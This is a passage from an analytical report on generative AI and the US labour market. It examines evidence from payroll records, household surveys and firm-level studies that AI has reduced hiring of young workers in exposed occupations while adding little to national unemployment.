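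Exposed occupations account for the weakness among the young. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. So for every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were 89 in exposed occupations at the end and 110 in the rest:

89 ÷ 110 = 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Almost half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so employment in the exposed ones fell by less than 19%. Nor is 19% the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Some of the growth may come from young people who would otherwise have gone into exposed work. Someone who becomes an electrician instead of a graphic designer, for example, widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in exposed occupations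 and raising it in less exposed ones.

By the same calculation, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable shortfall among experienced workers, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

Employment fell sharply among young software developers and customer service representatives, while the number of young home health aides grew. The dashboard also shows young women doing worse than young men. About 65% of the women work in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, compared with 51% of the men, and this difference seems to explain most of the extra damage to young women from exposure.

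### Fewer hires, not more departures

An occupation can lose young workers because employers hire fewer of them or because more of them leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire when a firm's payroll included someone who had not been on it the month before, and a separation when someone disappeared from it. After 2022, separation rates for young workers fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and fell at least as much in the most exposed, so the difference in young workers' employment between the two groups came from hiring.

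Workers also pass through this age group quickly. It spans four years, from the 22nd birthday to the 26th, and the comparison covers 43 months, so about nine in ten of the young workers counted in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026. The 11% fall mostly means that fewer young people were hired after them, not that employers dismissed one in nine of those already employed.

The lack of a gap among experienced workers is weaker evidence that AI caused the gap among beginners than it first appears, because most experienced workers already have jobs and a hiring freeze will hurt beginners most whatever its cause. A freeze may also hurt beginners in exposed occupations more than other beginners, because exposed jobs more often require a degree and more of their recruits start at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this problem. In response, they point to a similar gap in occupations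 that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although the sample of those younger workers is smaller and more erratic.

Employers do not seem to have cut base pay as well, and even starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relationship with exposure to AI. Azar and colleagues, by contrast, found a fall in starting pay. ADP's figures are actual salaries rather than partly modelled ones, but they exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly exposed jobs. A general fall in young workers' starting pay now looks less likely, but a fall is still possible in the office-based industries that Azar and colleagues studied.

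### Automated tasks and textbook knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use AI in each occupation. They used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, which separate automation, where users hand over a task, from use that complements the worker, such as checking a draft or learning something. They put both kinds of use and the overall amount of use into one regression to see which was associated with falling employment.

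Each additional standard deviation of automation was associated with about 10% lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25. The figure was about 4% for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 50. Complementary use had no significant relationship with employment among young workers and a small positive relationship with employment among workers over 40. Newer Anthropic data give similar results.

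This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved. A hiring freeze or higher interest rates could easily hurt beginners most, but there is no obvious reason either would do so mainly in jobs where people hand whole tasks to Claude. The evidence is still indirect, because Claude's users are not necessarily the employers in the payroll data. Tasks easy to hand to AI may also be easy to send abroad or automate with older software.

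Beginners may be more vulnerable because of the kind of knowledge they bring, an explanation much like Davis's for wages. Codified knowledge is what textbooks, courses and written procedures can teach. Tacit knowledge, such as knowing which of a client's complaints is serious, comes from practice. AI models learn from text, so they may replace codified knowledge more easily, and new graduates have little tacit knowledge.

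To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had an OpenAI model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on codified knowledge and on tacit knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the result for older workers holds when the analysis accounts for education, so the codified-knowledge ratings may mostly identify jobs that graduates do.

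If the explanation is right, firms that stop hiring beginners may later run short of the experienced staff whom AI makes more valuable. Ide points out in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) that people acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside experts.

### Why the headline number changed

The headline figure in earlier versions of the study was a relative decline of 13%, using data to July 2025, and then 16%, using data to September 2025. These figures came from a regression that removed the effects of anything that hit a whole firm at once, much as the ECB's sector fixed effects remove the effects of anything that hits a whole industry. If a software company loses a big customer and cuts every kind of job by 20%, the regression shows no gap between its young programmers and their less exposed colleagues, whereas the 19% calculation includes the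 lost programming jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices. The simple comparison also happens to be the one that held up. For the revision they improved the matching of ADP's job codes to exposure scores and filled in missing codes, and the regression turned out to be sensitive to these changes. An appendix gives the results for the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed:

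| Version of the firm-level regression | Relative fall, ages 22–25 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 release | 11% | Yes |
| August 2026 revision, same rules for including firms | 5% | No |
| August 2026 revision, looser rules | 7% | Yes |

The percentages are converted from the logarithms in the appendix, which is probably why the first differs from the headline figure of 13%. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth is steadier, at between 10% and 12% in all three versions.

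So the gap inside firms is smaller than 19%. The fair comparison is 15% to 19%, because the sequence 13, 16, 19 doesn't show the growth of one quantity. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists accept that the sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

### Other explanations for the gap

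The gap barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. This is evidence that neither the end of the technology hiring boom nor the tax change on research costs is the main cause. Five other measures of exposure give similar patterns, including the index by Felten and colleagues that the ECB's scores are based on.

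To test the remaining explanations, the researchers compared employment growth in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, holding other features of the occupations constant. The confidence intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Held constant | Gap in growth, ages 22–25 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −25.8 to −9.8 |
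| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Interest rates make no difference, and remote work makes little. The remote work result is the opposite of what Lambert and Schindler found in online CVs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis on ADP's data, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring, but remote work did not. The difference may come from the samples, or from defining "junior" by age instead of job title.

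Education is the serious problem, because accounting for it halves the gap between more and less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two possible explanations. AI may be good at exactly what colleges teach, so that a high share of graduates is part of what makes an occupation vulnerable. The larger estimate is then better, because adjusting for education removes some of AI's real effect. Or something else may have hurt graduate jobs, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller estimate is better. The two are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen about as much in less exposed occupations as in more exposed ones. This favours the second explanation, but the gap in non-graduate occupations favours the first.

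The timing is also mixed evidence for an effect of AI. Early in the pandemic, young workers in exposed occupations pulled ahead, gaining about 13 points on those in the least exposed occupations by mid-2020. They had lost that gain by November 2022 and have since fallen another 17 or 18 points behind. A return to normal can't explain the later decline, because it took them below their old level. But the decline was already under way when ChatGPT appeared. According to the dashboard, the fall becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, and the earlier part had causes other than AI.

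### ADP's customers and the rest of the country

The firms in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. The sample also excludes start-ups because it follows a fixed set of firms, so if young programmers have moved to new companies, it would show a fall in their employment that did not happen nationally.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in ADP's records but only 2.2 points in the survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The difference depends heavily on the industry:

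| Industries | Gap in ADP records | Gap in the ACS |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

In the first group, the two sources agree closely. In the second, the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than others. Part of that may be an artefact of the Census Bureau's 2024 revision to its population estimates, which followed a change in how it measures immigration. Without the survey's weights, the overall gap is 4.7 points, still far below ADP's figure. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate for young Americans in general, but the problem in office-based industries looks real.

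### Independent evidence from the Census Bureau

Government tax and payroll records cover many more employers than ADP's data do. In *You're (not) Hired* (April 2026), Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau used the bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which link employers' records to those of their workers. The data give workers' ages but not their occupations, so Tucker compared industries within each state by how exposed their typical jobs are to AI. This method classifies workers by industry, whatever their own job, so a receptionist at a software company counts as exposed.

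Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by a statistically adjusted 12% in the most exposed fifth of these groups and held steady in less exposed industries. Here too, the main cause was reduced hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce it is measured against had shrunk. If a firm with 100 young workers cuts its hiring from 40 a year to 35, the rate falls from 40% to 35%. Once the firm has only 88 young workers, hiring 35 a year brings the rate back to about 40%.

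Tucker estimates that unexpected changes in interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025. Some of the trends also shifted around the start of the pandemic, and Tucker considers remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons. However, just when ChatGPT appeared, companies' hiring of young people to replace staff who had left dropped abruptly compared with their hiring of older workers in the same industries.

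This is valuable support because it doesn't depend on ADP's customers. But the abruptness is puzzling, because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months of its release.

### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Neither ADP's records nor Tucker's data show which employers use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tried to identify those that do. They searched almost 200 million job adverts for jobs that involved bringing generative AI into the firm's own work, and counted any firm that had advertised one as an adopter. They found 10,433 adopters among about 281,000 American firms. They then used LinkedIn CVs to follow each firm's junior and senior staff from 2015 to March 2025.

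Junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms until the end of 2022. Six quarters later, it was about 9% lower at adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment kept growing. Hosseini and Lichtinger found about the same result when they compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally. The decline was steeper in occupations highly exposed to AI.

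Each quarter, the average firm that adopted AI hired about four fewer juniors than it otherwise would have, and about one fewer junior left the firm. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as about 80%, but they divide it by the average for all firms, about five junior hires a quarter. Adopters are much larger and average 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so the drop is probably closer to a quarter of their own junior hiring.

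The fall in junior employment began in early 2023, when most of the 10,433 firms had not yet advertised for anyone to introduce AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers acted on expectations, since leaving a post empty is cheaper than filling it and dismissing someone later. That would also explain the abrupt drop in Tucker's data. If those employers overestimated AI, junior hiring could recover. But the kinds of firms that later adopted AI, many of them in technology and professional services, may have been cutting junior hiring for other reasons. A second test partly addresses this possibility by tracking each firm relative to its own adoption date. Junior employment shows no unusual trend in the two years before adoption, begins to fall about two quarters after it, and is 8% lower after two years.

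Not all the evidence agrees. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found similar patterns by age in Denmark, but the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Iscenko and Curto Millet's finding that US job adverts for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. Adverts are a less precise measure than hires, because a firm can leave an advert up without filling the post, but a shift away from juniors should normally appear in both.

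AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in exposed office jobs. The link with automated tasks and the decline after adoption are hard to explain otherwise. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the education results suggest it could easily be half the headline gap or less.

### How the total stays steady

Young workers are a small part of the workforce, so even a large shortfall among them hardly affects the total. The dashboard puts 22- to 25-year-olds at 7.4% of the sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths. For every 1,000 workers in the sample at the start, the figures are roughly:

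| Group | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | 42 | 38 | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, other occupations | 32 | 35 | +10% |
| All other ages | 926 | 987 | +7% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,060 | +6% |

If exposed young workers had kept pace, there would have been about 46 of them at the end instead of 38. The difference, calculated before rounding, is nine jobs per 1,000. With those jobs, total employment would have grown by about 7% instead of 6%, assuming that nobody else had fewer jobs as a result. A difference of one percentage point over three and a half years is easy to miss among everything else that affects employment.

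The trouble among young workers is separate from the ECB's 15-point gap, because payroll records show a much smaller gap across all ages. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment across all ages has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations since ChatGPT's release and by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth, which adds up to a gap of about 3 points by spring 2026. The two studies need not match, since they rank occupations differently and the ECB's comparison starts in 2019. But the payroll records give little reason to think that generative AI has opened a 15-point gap for workers of all ages.

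ADP's records also don't show what happened to the young people these firms didn't hire. They may be working for an employer outside the sample, still in education, or looking for a job.

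## What household surveys show about unemployment

Payroll records cover only people with jobs, so the US government uses a household survey to count people who want work and don't have it. The Census Bureau interviews tens of thousands of households every month for the Current Population Survey (CPS), and BLS uses the answers to calculate the official unemployment rate. People without a job generally count as unemployed only if they have actively looked for one in the past four weeks, and otherwise count as outside the labour force.

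The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). That month, 6.9 million people were unemployed, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which collects BLS figures. The rate was about 3.6% when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It peaked at 10.8% in late 1982, 10.0% in October 2009 and 14.8% in April 2020. So Tech.co was right that mass unemployment has not arrived, but AI may still have raised the rate by a fraction of a point, or by much more for some groups.

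### Why the rate fell while hiring stalled

Unemployment edged down in November from the 4.1% that BLS reported for October in *The Employment Situation* (2026). The drop is less reassuring than it looks because it came from about 178,000 people leaving the labour force. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and BLS lowered its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

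A change of a tenth of a point in one month means little, but the same thing happened over the whole year. The rate was 4.6% in November 2025, according to BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2025), and Rainey reports that the labour force has since shrunk by a million. These figures imply that the number of unemployed people fell by about a million while the number employed hardly changed. If the million who left had stayed and looked for work without success, the rate would still be about 4.6%.

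Most of the people who left the labour force were probably not displaced workers, since people also leave when they retire, return to education or move abroad. These figures also don't show any link between their leaving and AI. But when employment isn't growing, a falling unemployment rate is weak evidence that displaced workers are finding new jobs.

Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, thinks employers are short of workers because "most people who want to work already have jobs". A shortage should lead employers to raise pay to attract workers, but hourly wages rose by 3% over the year, less than the 3.7% rise in prices.

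### How slower hiring raises unemployment

Unemployment depends on how fast people lose jobs and how fast they find them. The separation rate, s, is the share of employed people who become unemployed in a given month. The job-finding rate, f, is the share of unemployed people who find work. If u is the unemployment rate, then each month s × (1 − u) of the labour force becomes unemployed and f × u finds work. The rate is steady when these two flows are equal:

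s × (1 − u) = f × u

u = s ÷ (s + f)

If s is 1% and f is 25%, unemployment settles at 1 ÷ 26, or 3.8%. If f then falls to 20%, unemployment rises to 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, even though people lose their jobs at the same rate as before. Unemployed people now take an average of five months to find a job instead of four, so more of them are looking at any one time. Unemployment rises fairly quickly, reaching 4.3% after three months and 4.5% after six.

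| Monthly separation rate | Monthly job-finding rate | Steady unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 25% | 3.8% |
| 1.0% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 0.8% | 20% | 3.8% |
| 1.0% | 9% | 10.0% |
| 2.8% | 25% | 10.1% |

When separations and job-finding both fall by a fifth, unemployment stays at 3.8%, but people who lose their jobs take longer to find another. The unemployment rate can therefore stay steady while the market gets worse for job seekers. The table also shows that for unemployment to match its 2009 peak, job-finding would have to fall by almost two-thirds or separations would have to nearly triple.

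There are signs that unemployed people are searching longer for work. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025, but in most age and education groups, people who have looked for six months or longer make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic. Graduates are still less likely than others to be among the long-term unemployed, but the gap is shrinking.

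The formula leaves out everyone who enters or leaves the labour force. This is a serious omission for graduates, who usually enter it from education.

### Studies that found no effect

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, looks for disruption across the whole economy. Its researchers report their first results, which cover the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI barely changed, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs. The mix of occupations had changed slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. In an update on 14 October 2026, the lab still found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment,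 according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Steady shares can be consistent with the ECB's 15-point gap, because the high-risk group's share of all jobs fell by only two percentage points in six years. At that pace, the shift over 33 months would be about one percentage point, which is easy to miss in a household survey. The Yale researchers also don't adjust exposure for complementarity, so their groups differ from the ECB's. They accept that their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one that is just beginning.

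In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Massenkoff and McCrory argue that trade policy and the business cycle can obscure AI's effects in national unemployment figures, so they compared workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Using their "observed exposure" score, they found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, as dig.watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk* reports.

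One possible exception was a 14% fall in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 were finding jobs in exposed occupations, according to Digital Applied (2026). Massenkoff and McCrory call this result only marginally significant, so chance could fairly easily explain it.

An earlier study by Serdar Ozkan and Nicholas Sullivan of the St. Louis Fed reached a more worrying conclusion. According to CFO Dive, they found "a striking correlation" in 2025 between how widely occupations had adopted AI and how much their unemployment had risen since 2022. But the unemployment insurance records analysed by Frank and colleagues show that 2022 was an unusually good year for office and computing workers, so a return to normal would produce some of the same pattern.

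### Longer searches, not more job losses

Studies from the second half of 2026 mostly find that workers exposed to AI are having more trouble. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Cleveland Fed in November, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. They were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs any faster.

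Ahn and Carollo (2026), both at the Federal Reserve Board, reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. They scored each person in the CPS on how much of the person's occupation AI could in theory do, and on how far employers had adopted AI, measured by the share of job adverts that asked for AI skills. Workers with high scores on both have lower unemployment than others because they lose their jobs less often. But their unemployment has risen more since the arrival of large language models, because their job-finding rate has fallen further. Job losses changed by about the same amount in every group.

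These workers also became less likely to move straight from one employer to another, which matches the drop that Azar and colleagues found. Ahn and Carollo see recent signs of recovery in both kinds of hiring. They suggest that employers may have held back on hiring partly because they were unsure what AI could do, in which case some of the weakness could be temporary.

The Richmond Fed published two studies in August that divide people by their work history. The first, *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), distinguishes a "primary" group, about 55% of the population, who almost always have a job, from a "secondary" group, about 14%, who are also committed to working but become unemployed more often. Most of the remaining 31% have only loose ties to the labour market. The table shows how far the monthly job-finding rate fell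 for the primary and secondary groups in the Great Recession of 2007–09 and again after November 2022.

| Period | Primary group | Secondary group |
|---|---|---|
| Great Recession | −19 points | −10 points |
| November 2022 to September 2025 | −13 points | −2 points |

Job-finding rates fell mainly for people with the steadiest careers, who normally find new work fastest, whereas in a recession they fall sharply for everyone. Since 2023 they have also fallen most in the occupations most exposed to AI. In earlier years, exposed and unexposed workers left unemployment at rates that moved closely together.

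Some of these declines are a return to normal. In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, published in January 2026, Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed note that job-finding rates rose considerably for most groups in 2022 as the economy recovered from the pandemic. By late 2025, the rates were near or slightly below their 2016–19 averages. The 13-point fall is measured from a peak in November 2022, so the fall from an ordinary year is smaller.

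The difference between groups is harder to explain as a return to normal, but a slump in technology hiring, or another problem specific to office work, would also make programmers and financial analysts take longer to find work than construction workers. Business Journal Daily's *Job Advantage for College Grads Shrinks, Economic Adviser Says* describes earlier research by Kaymak and Alexander Cline. Before 2000, recent graduates spent less time unemployed than people with only a high school education, but that advantage has been disappearing since. Part of what looks like an effect of AI on exposed workers could be a continuation of this older decline.

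### How much this adds to national unemployment

A large fall in a small group's job-finding rate can have little effect on the national rate. Suppose 10% of unemployed people belong to a group whose monthly chance of leaving unemployment falls by 12 percentage points, while 50% belong to a group whose chance falls by 3 points. The first group lowers the overall rate by 1.2 points, and the second lowers it by 1.5.

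Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, made this calculation with CPS data from July 2023 to March 2026. They counted everyone who left unemployment, including people who stopped looking. Workers in the less exposed half of occupations accounted for about half of the total decline. Primary workers in the more exposed half had the steepest fall, but so few of the unemployed are in this group that it accounted for at most a third of the total. Changes in the make-up of the unemployed explained less than 3%.

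Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI is an important cause of the decline but not the main one. Their calculation attributes the extra trouble of exposed workers to AI, and whatever all groups share to the wider economy. Exposed workers may have had extra trouble for other reasons, which would make AI's part smaller. But the calculation may also understate AI's part. If a programmer who can't find programming work applies for jobs in shops, the other applicants there also wait longer, and the calculation attributes their delay to the wider economy. The ECB's regression has the same missing intercept problem.

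Other economists have tried to estimate AI's effect on the unemployment rate itself:

| Estimate | Addition to the unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| Atkinson and Yamco, young workers only | At most 0.1 points |
| Morgan Stanley, an investment bank | 0.15 points |
| Ahn and Carollo, theoretical model | 0.1 to 0.15 points |
| Ahn and Carollo, statistical estimate | About 0.2 points |

The Morgan Stanley figure comes from Allwork.Space's *AI Is Starting To Push Young Workers Out Of The Job Market* (2026). Ahn and Carollo made a statistical estimate of the natural rate of unemployment, which is roughly the rate that remains when the economy is neither booming nor slumping. They separated the long-term trends in each group's job-loss rate (s) and job-finding rate (f) from the ups and downs of the business cycle, then put the trends into the formula s ÷ (s + f). They estimate that the natural rate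 rose by about 0.2 percentage points between the arrival of large language models and mid-2026, but stress that the uncertainty is considerable.

Two-tenths of a percentage point of the unemployment rate is about 340,000 people, or one in 20 of those unemployed in November 2026. Unemployment would return to its 2009 peak only if more than ten million additional people were out of work.

The number of "missing" office jobs is much larger. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US. The study found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005–19 had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers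 "aren't being laid off" but were never hired, and that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may be partly responsible.

Few of those 1.5 million jobs can have added someone to unemployment. If they all had, the unemployment rate without those people would be about 3.1%, lower than at any time since the 1950s. Most of the people who might have held these jobs must be working elsewhere, studying or outside the labour force. A shrinking labour force would also keep employment below its earlier trend even without AI.

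### People with no previous occupation

The CPS is particularly weak at tracking beginners because it records unemployed people under the occupation of their last job, not the job they want. A computer science graduate who worked in a café as a student and now can't find a programming job is counted as an unemployed café worker. A graduate who has never worked is recorded with no occupation. So even if AI has closed off entry to programming, measured unemployment among programmers may not rise.

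Atkinson and Yamco avoided the problem by looking at the jobs people move into. They used the GPT-4 exposure ratings to divide occupations into three groups of equal employment, and averaged the data over 12 months because the CPS includes few young people in any one group. Among 20- to 24-year-olds, the share of employment in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Employment was steady or rising in every other combination of age and exposure.

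The difference in unemployment between exposed and other occupations came from young people entering the labour force. Since November 2023, the share of young entrants who start work in a highly exposed occupation in their first month, without first being unemployed, has fallen by more than three percentage points, while the share for the least exposed occupations has held steady. Past business cycles show no similar pattern. Layoffs did not explain the difference, and neither did job-finding among young people who were already unemployed, which fell about as much in exposed occupations as in others.

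People aged 20 to 24 are about 9% of the labour force, so even if everyone behind the 0.9-point decline had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by less than 0.1 points (0.9 × 0.09). Atkinson and Yamco add that something else related to exposure, such as education, could be the real cause of the decline.

The Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso seem to contradict this, because they found only a modest fall in job-finding among new entrants and dropped them from the rest of their analysis. But they counted only entrants who were already unemployed and looking for any kind of work. Their figures would miss a decline in moves straight from university into office jobs, because people who make those moves are never counted as unemployed. An unemployed entrant who settles for restaurant work also counts as having found a job.

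### The graduates of summer 2026

2026 was a reasonable year to expect a sudden rise in graduate unemployment if AI was going to cause one. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that the year's graduates could face the highest graduate unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using CPS data up to August. They studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who are no longer in education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year because so many people graduate at once, so summer figures should be compared with those from earlier summers.

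Fairlie and Wu found no unusual jump in unemployment among new graduates, which rose in June and then began to fall, as in other years. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. These comparisons help separate problems specific to new graduates from those that affect all graduates or all young people.

The researchers then widened the definition of unemployment to include graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, which again did not increase significantly in 2026. Finally, they tested whether unemployment in 2026 was related to exposure to AI or to how easily people can do an occupation from home, and found some evidence of a link with remote work.

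This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence against a gradual effect since 2022, because Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the four years before it. If AI had already raised graduate unemployment in 2024 and 2025, 2026 would look normal by comparison. Their measures also leave out graduates who stay in education because they can't find work, and count graduates who take shop jobs as employed.

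*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper published the same month, comes closer to measuring those losses because it groups graduates by major, which works even for people who have never had a job. Among graduates with the most exposed majors, employment just after graduation had fallen by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them had gone into lower-paying industries. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026), another September article, from the Dallas Fed, likewise linked AI to weaker demand for graduates in jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

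Employment could fall among graduates with exposed majors without contradicting Fairlie and Wu's result for all graduates. If a fifth of graduates had such majors, a 5-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only one point. A change that small could easily go undetected in the CPS. With 1,000 graduates in the sample each summer and an unemployment rate of 8%, the rate would have to change by about 2.4 points from one summer to the next to be distinguishable from chance.

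### Why the results differ

The studies define exposed workers in different ways and do not all count the same people.

| Study | How it identifies workers affected by AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab | Share of tasks ChatGPT could speed up | No link with unemployment |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Recorded use of Claude, combined with theoretical ratings | No systematic rise in unemployment |
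| Atkinson and Yamco | GPT-4 ratings of the jobs people enter | Fewer young people entering exposed jobs |
| Ahn and Carollo | Theoretical exposure and employers' demand for AI skills | Slower job-finding |
| Borovičková and Macaluso | AI patents compared with the tasks of a person's current or last job | Slower job-finding |
| Fairlie and Wu | Mainly being a recent graduate | No jump in summer 2026 |

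Some of the measures rate very different workers as exposed to AI. Borovičková and Macaluso use Webb's patent scores, which are high for programmers, engineers and financial analysts. In Atkinson and Yamco's most exposed third, the most common occupations are retail supervisors, secretaries and customer service representatives. Rai found almost no correlation between Webb's scores and the GPT-4 ratings, so Borovičková and Macaluso's Richmond Fed result isn't just a repeat of the results based on those ratings. The similar findings could mean that the effect of AI is robust, or that job-finding has slowed in many kinds of skilled work for reasons unrelated to AI.

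If AI has added 0.2 percentage points to national unemployment and all of it falls on the more exposed half of the workforce, unemployment in that half is 0.4 points higher. A study may well fail to detect a difference that small, especially after dividing the sample by age. A finding of no significant rise can therefore be consistent with a national rise of 0.2 points.

Studying the flows separately helps to some extent, because separations and job-finding can both fall without changing the unemployment rate. Kaymak, Ahn and Carollo, and Borovičková and Macaluso all did this.

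### What has changed since June 2026

In June, Moder and Pommer could reasonably cite Massenkoff and McCrory's result. Later evidence still shows no mass unemployment, and the summer of 2026 passed without the jump that some had predicted. But exposed workers' unemployment has probably now risen modestly, because people who lose their jobs are taking longer to find new ones.

AI's role in the slowdown is less certain than the slowdown itself. Most of these studies use the same survey and start from the unusually strong labour market of 2022, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. AI could plausibly have added one or two tenths of a percentage point to the national unemployment rate, but none of the studies can rule out an effect close to zero.

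Slower job-finding would also make any future wave of layoffs raise unemployment more. If 25% of unemployed workers find jobs each month, a rise in monthly separations from 1% to 1.5% increases the steady unemployment rate by 1.8 percentage points, to 5.7%. If only 20% find jobs, the same rise adds 2.2 points and takes the rate to 7.0%. So far, household surveys show no such rise in separations among exposed workers.

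## What firms do and what employers say

Moder and Pommer had no data on which employers used AI, but other researchers have measured adoption firm by firm. Firm-level data make it easier to separate the effects of AI from other causes, and to check whether firms that save labour with AI go on to win business and hire.

### American companies up to 2023

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used LinkedIn profiles to identify how each company used AI. They searched for staff who described building or introducing AI for their employer, and used a language model to extract more than a million specific uses from the descriptions, such as forecasting fraud in car lending. They then compared the wording of each use with about 20,000 task descriptions in O*NET. A task counts as exposed to a use if the two are closer in meaning than 95% of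 all pairs. The main analysis covers publicly traded companies from 2014 to 2023.

Exposure therefore depends on the employer as well as the occupation. At JPMorgan Chase, accountants are among the most exposed staff because the bank uses AI to detect fraud and make financial forecasts. At Walmart, purchasing managers are highly exposed because the company uses AI for pricing and supply chains. The measure for each task is:

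Exposure = share of the firm's AI uses relevant to the task × log(1 + number of AI uses at the firm)

If a bank has 99 AI uses and 10% of them are relevant to reviewing loan applications, that task's exposure is 0.10 × log(100), or 0.46. The logarithm stops the biggest adopters from dominating. A bank with ten times as many uses and the same share relevant has only about one and a half times the exposure.

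When a task's exposure to AI at a firm rose by one standard deviation, demand for the related skills in the firm's job adverts fell by 2% relative to other tasks. Hampole and colleagues take this as a sign that AI was replacing labour in those tasks. But an occupation combines different tasks, so the effect on the occupation as a whole depends on how the exposure is spread across them.

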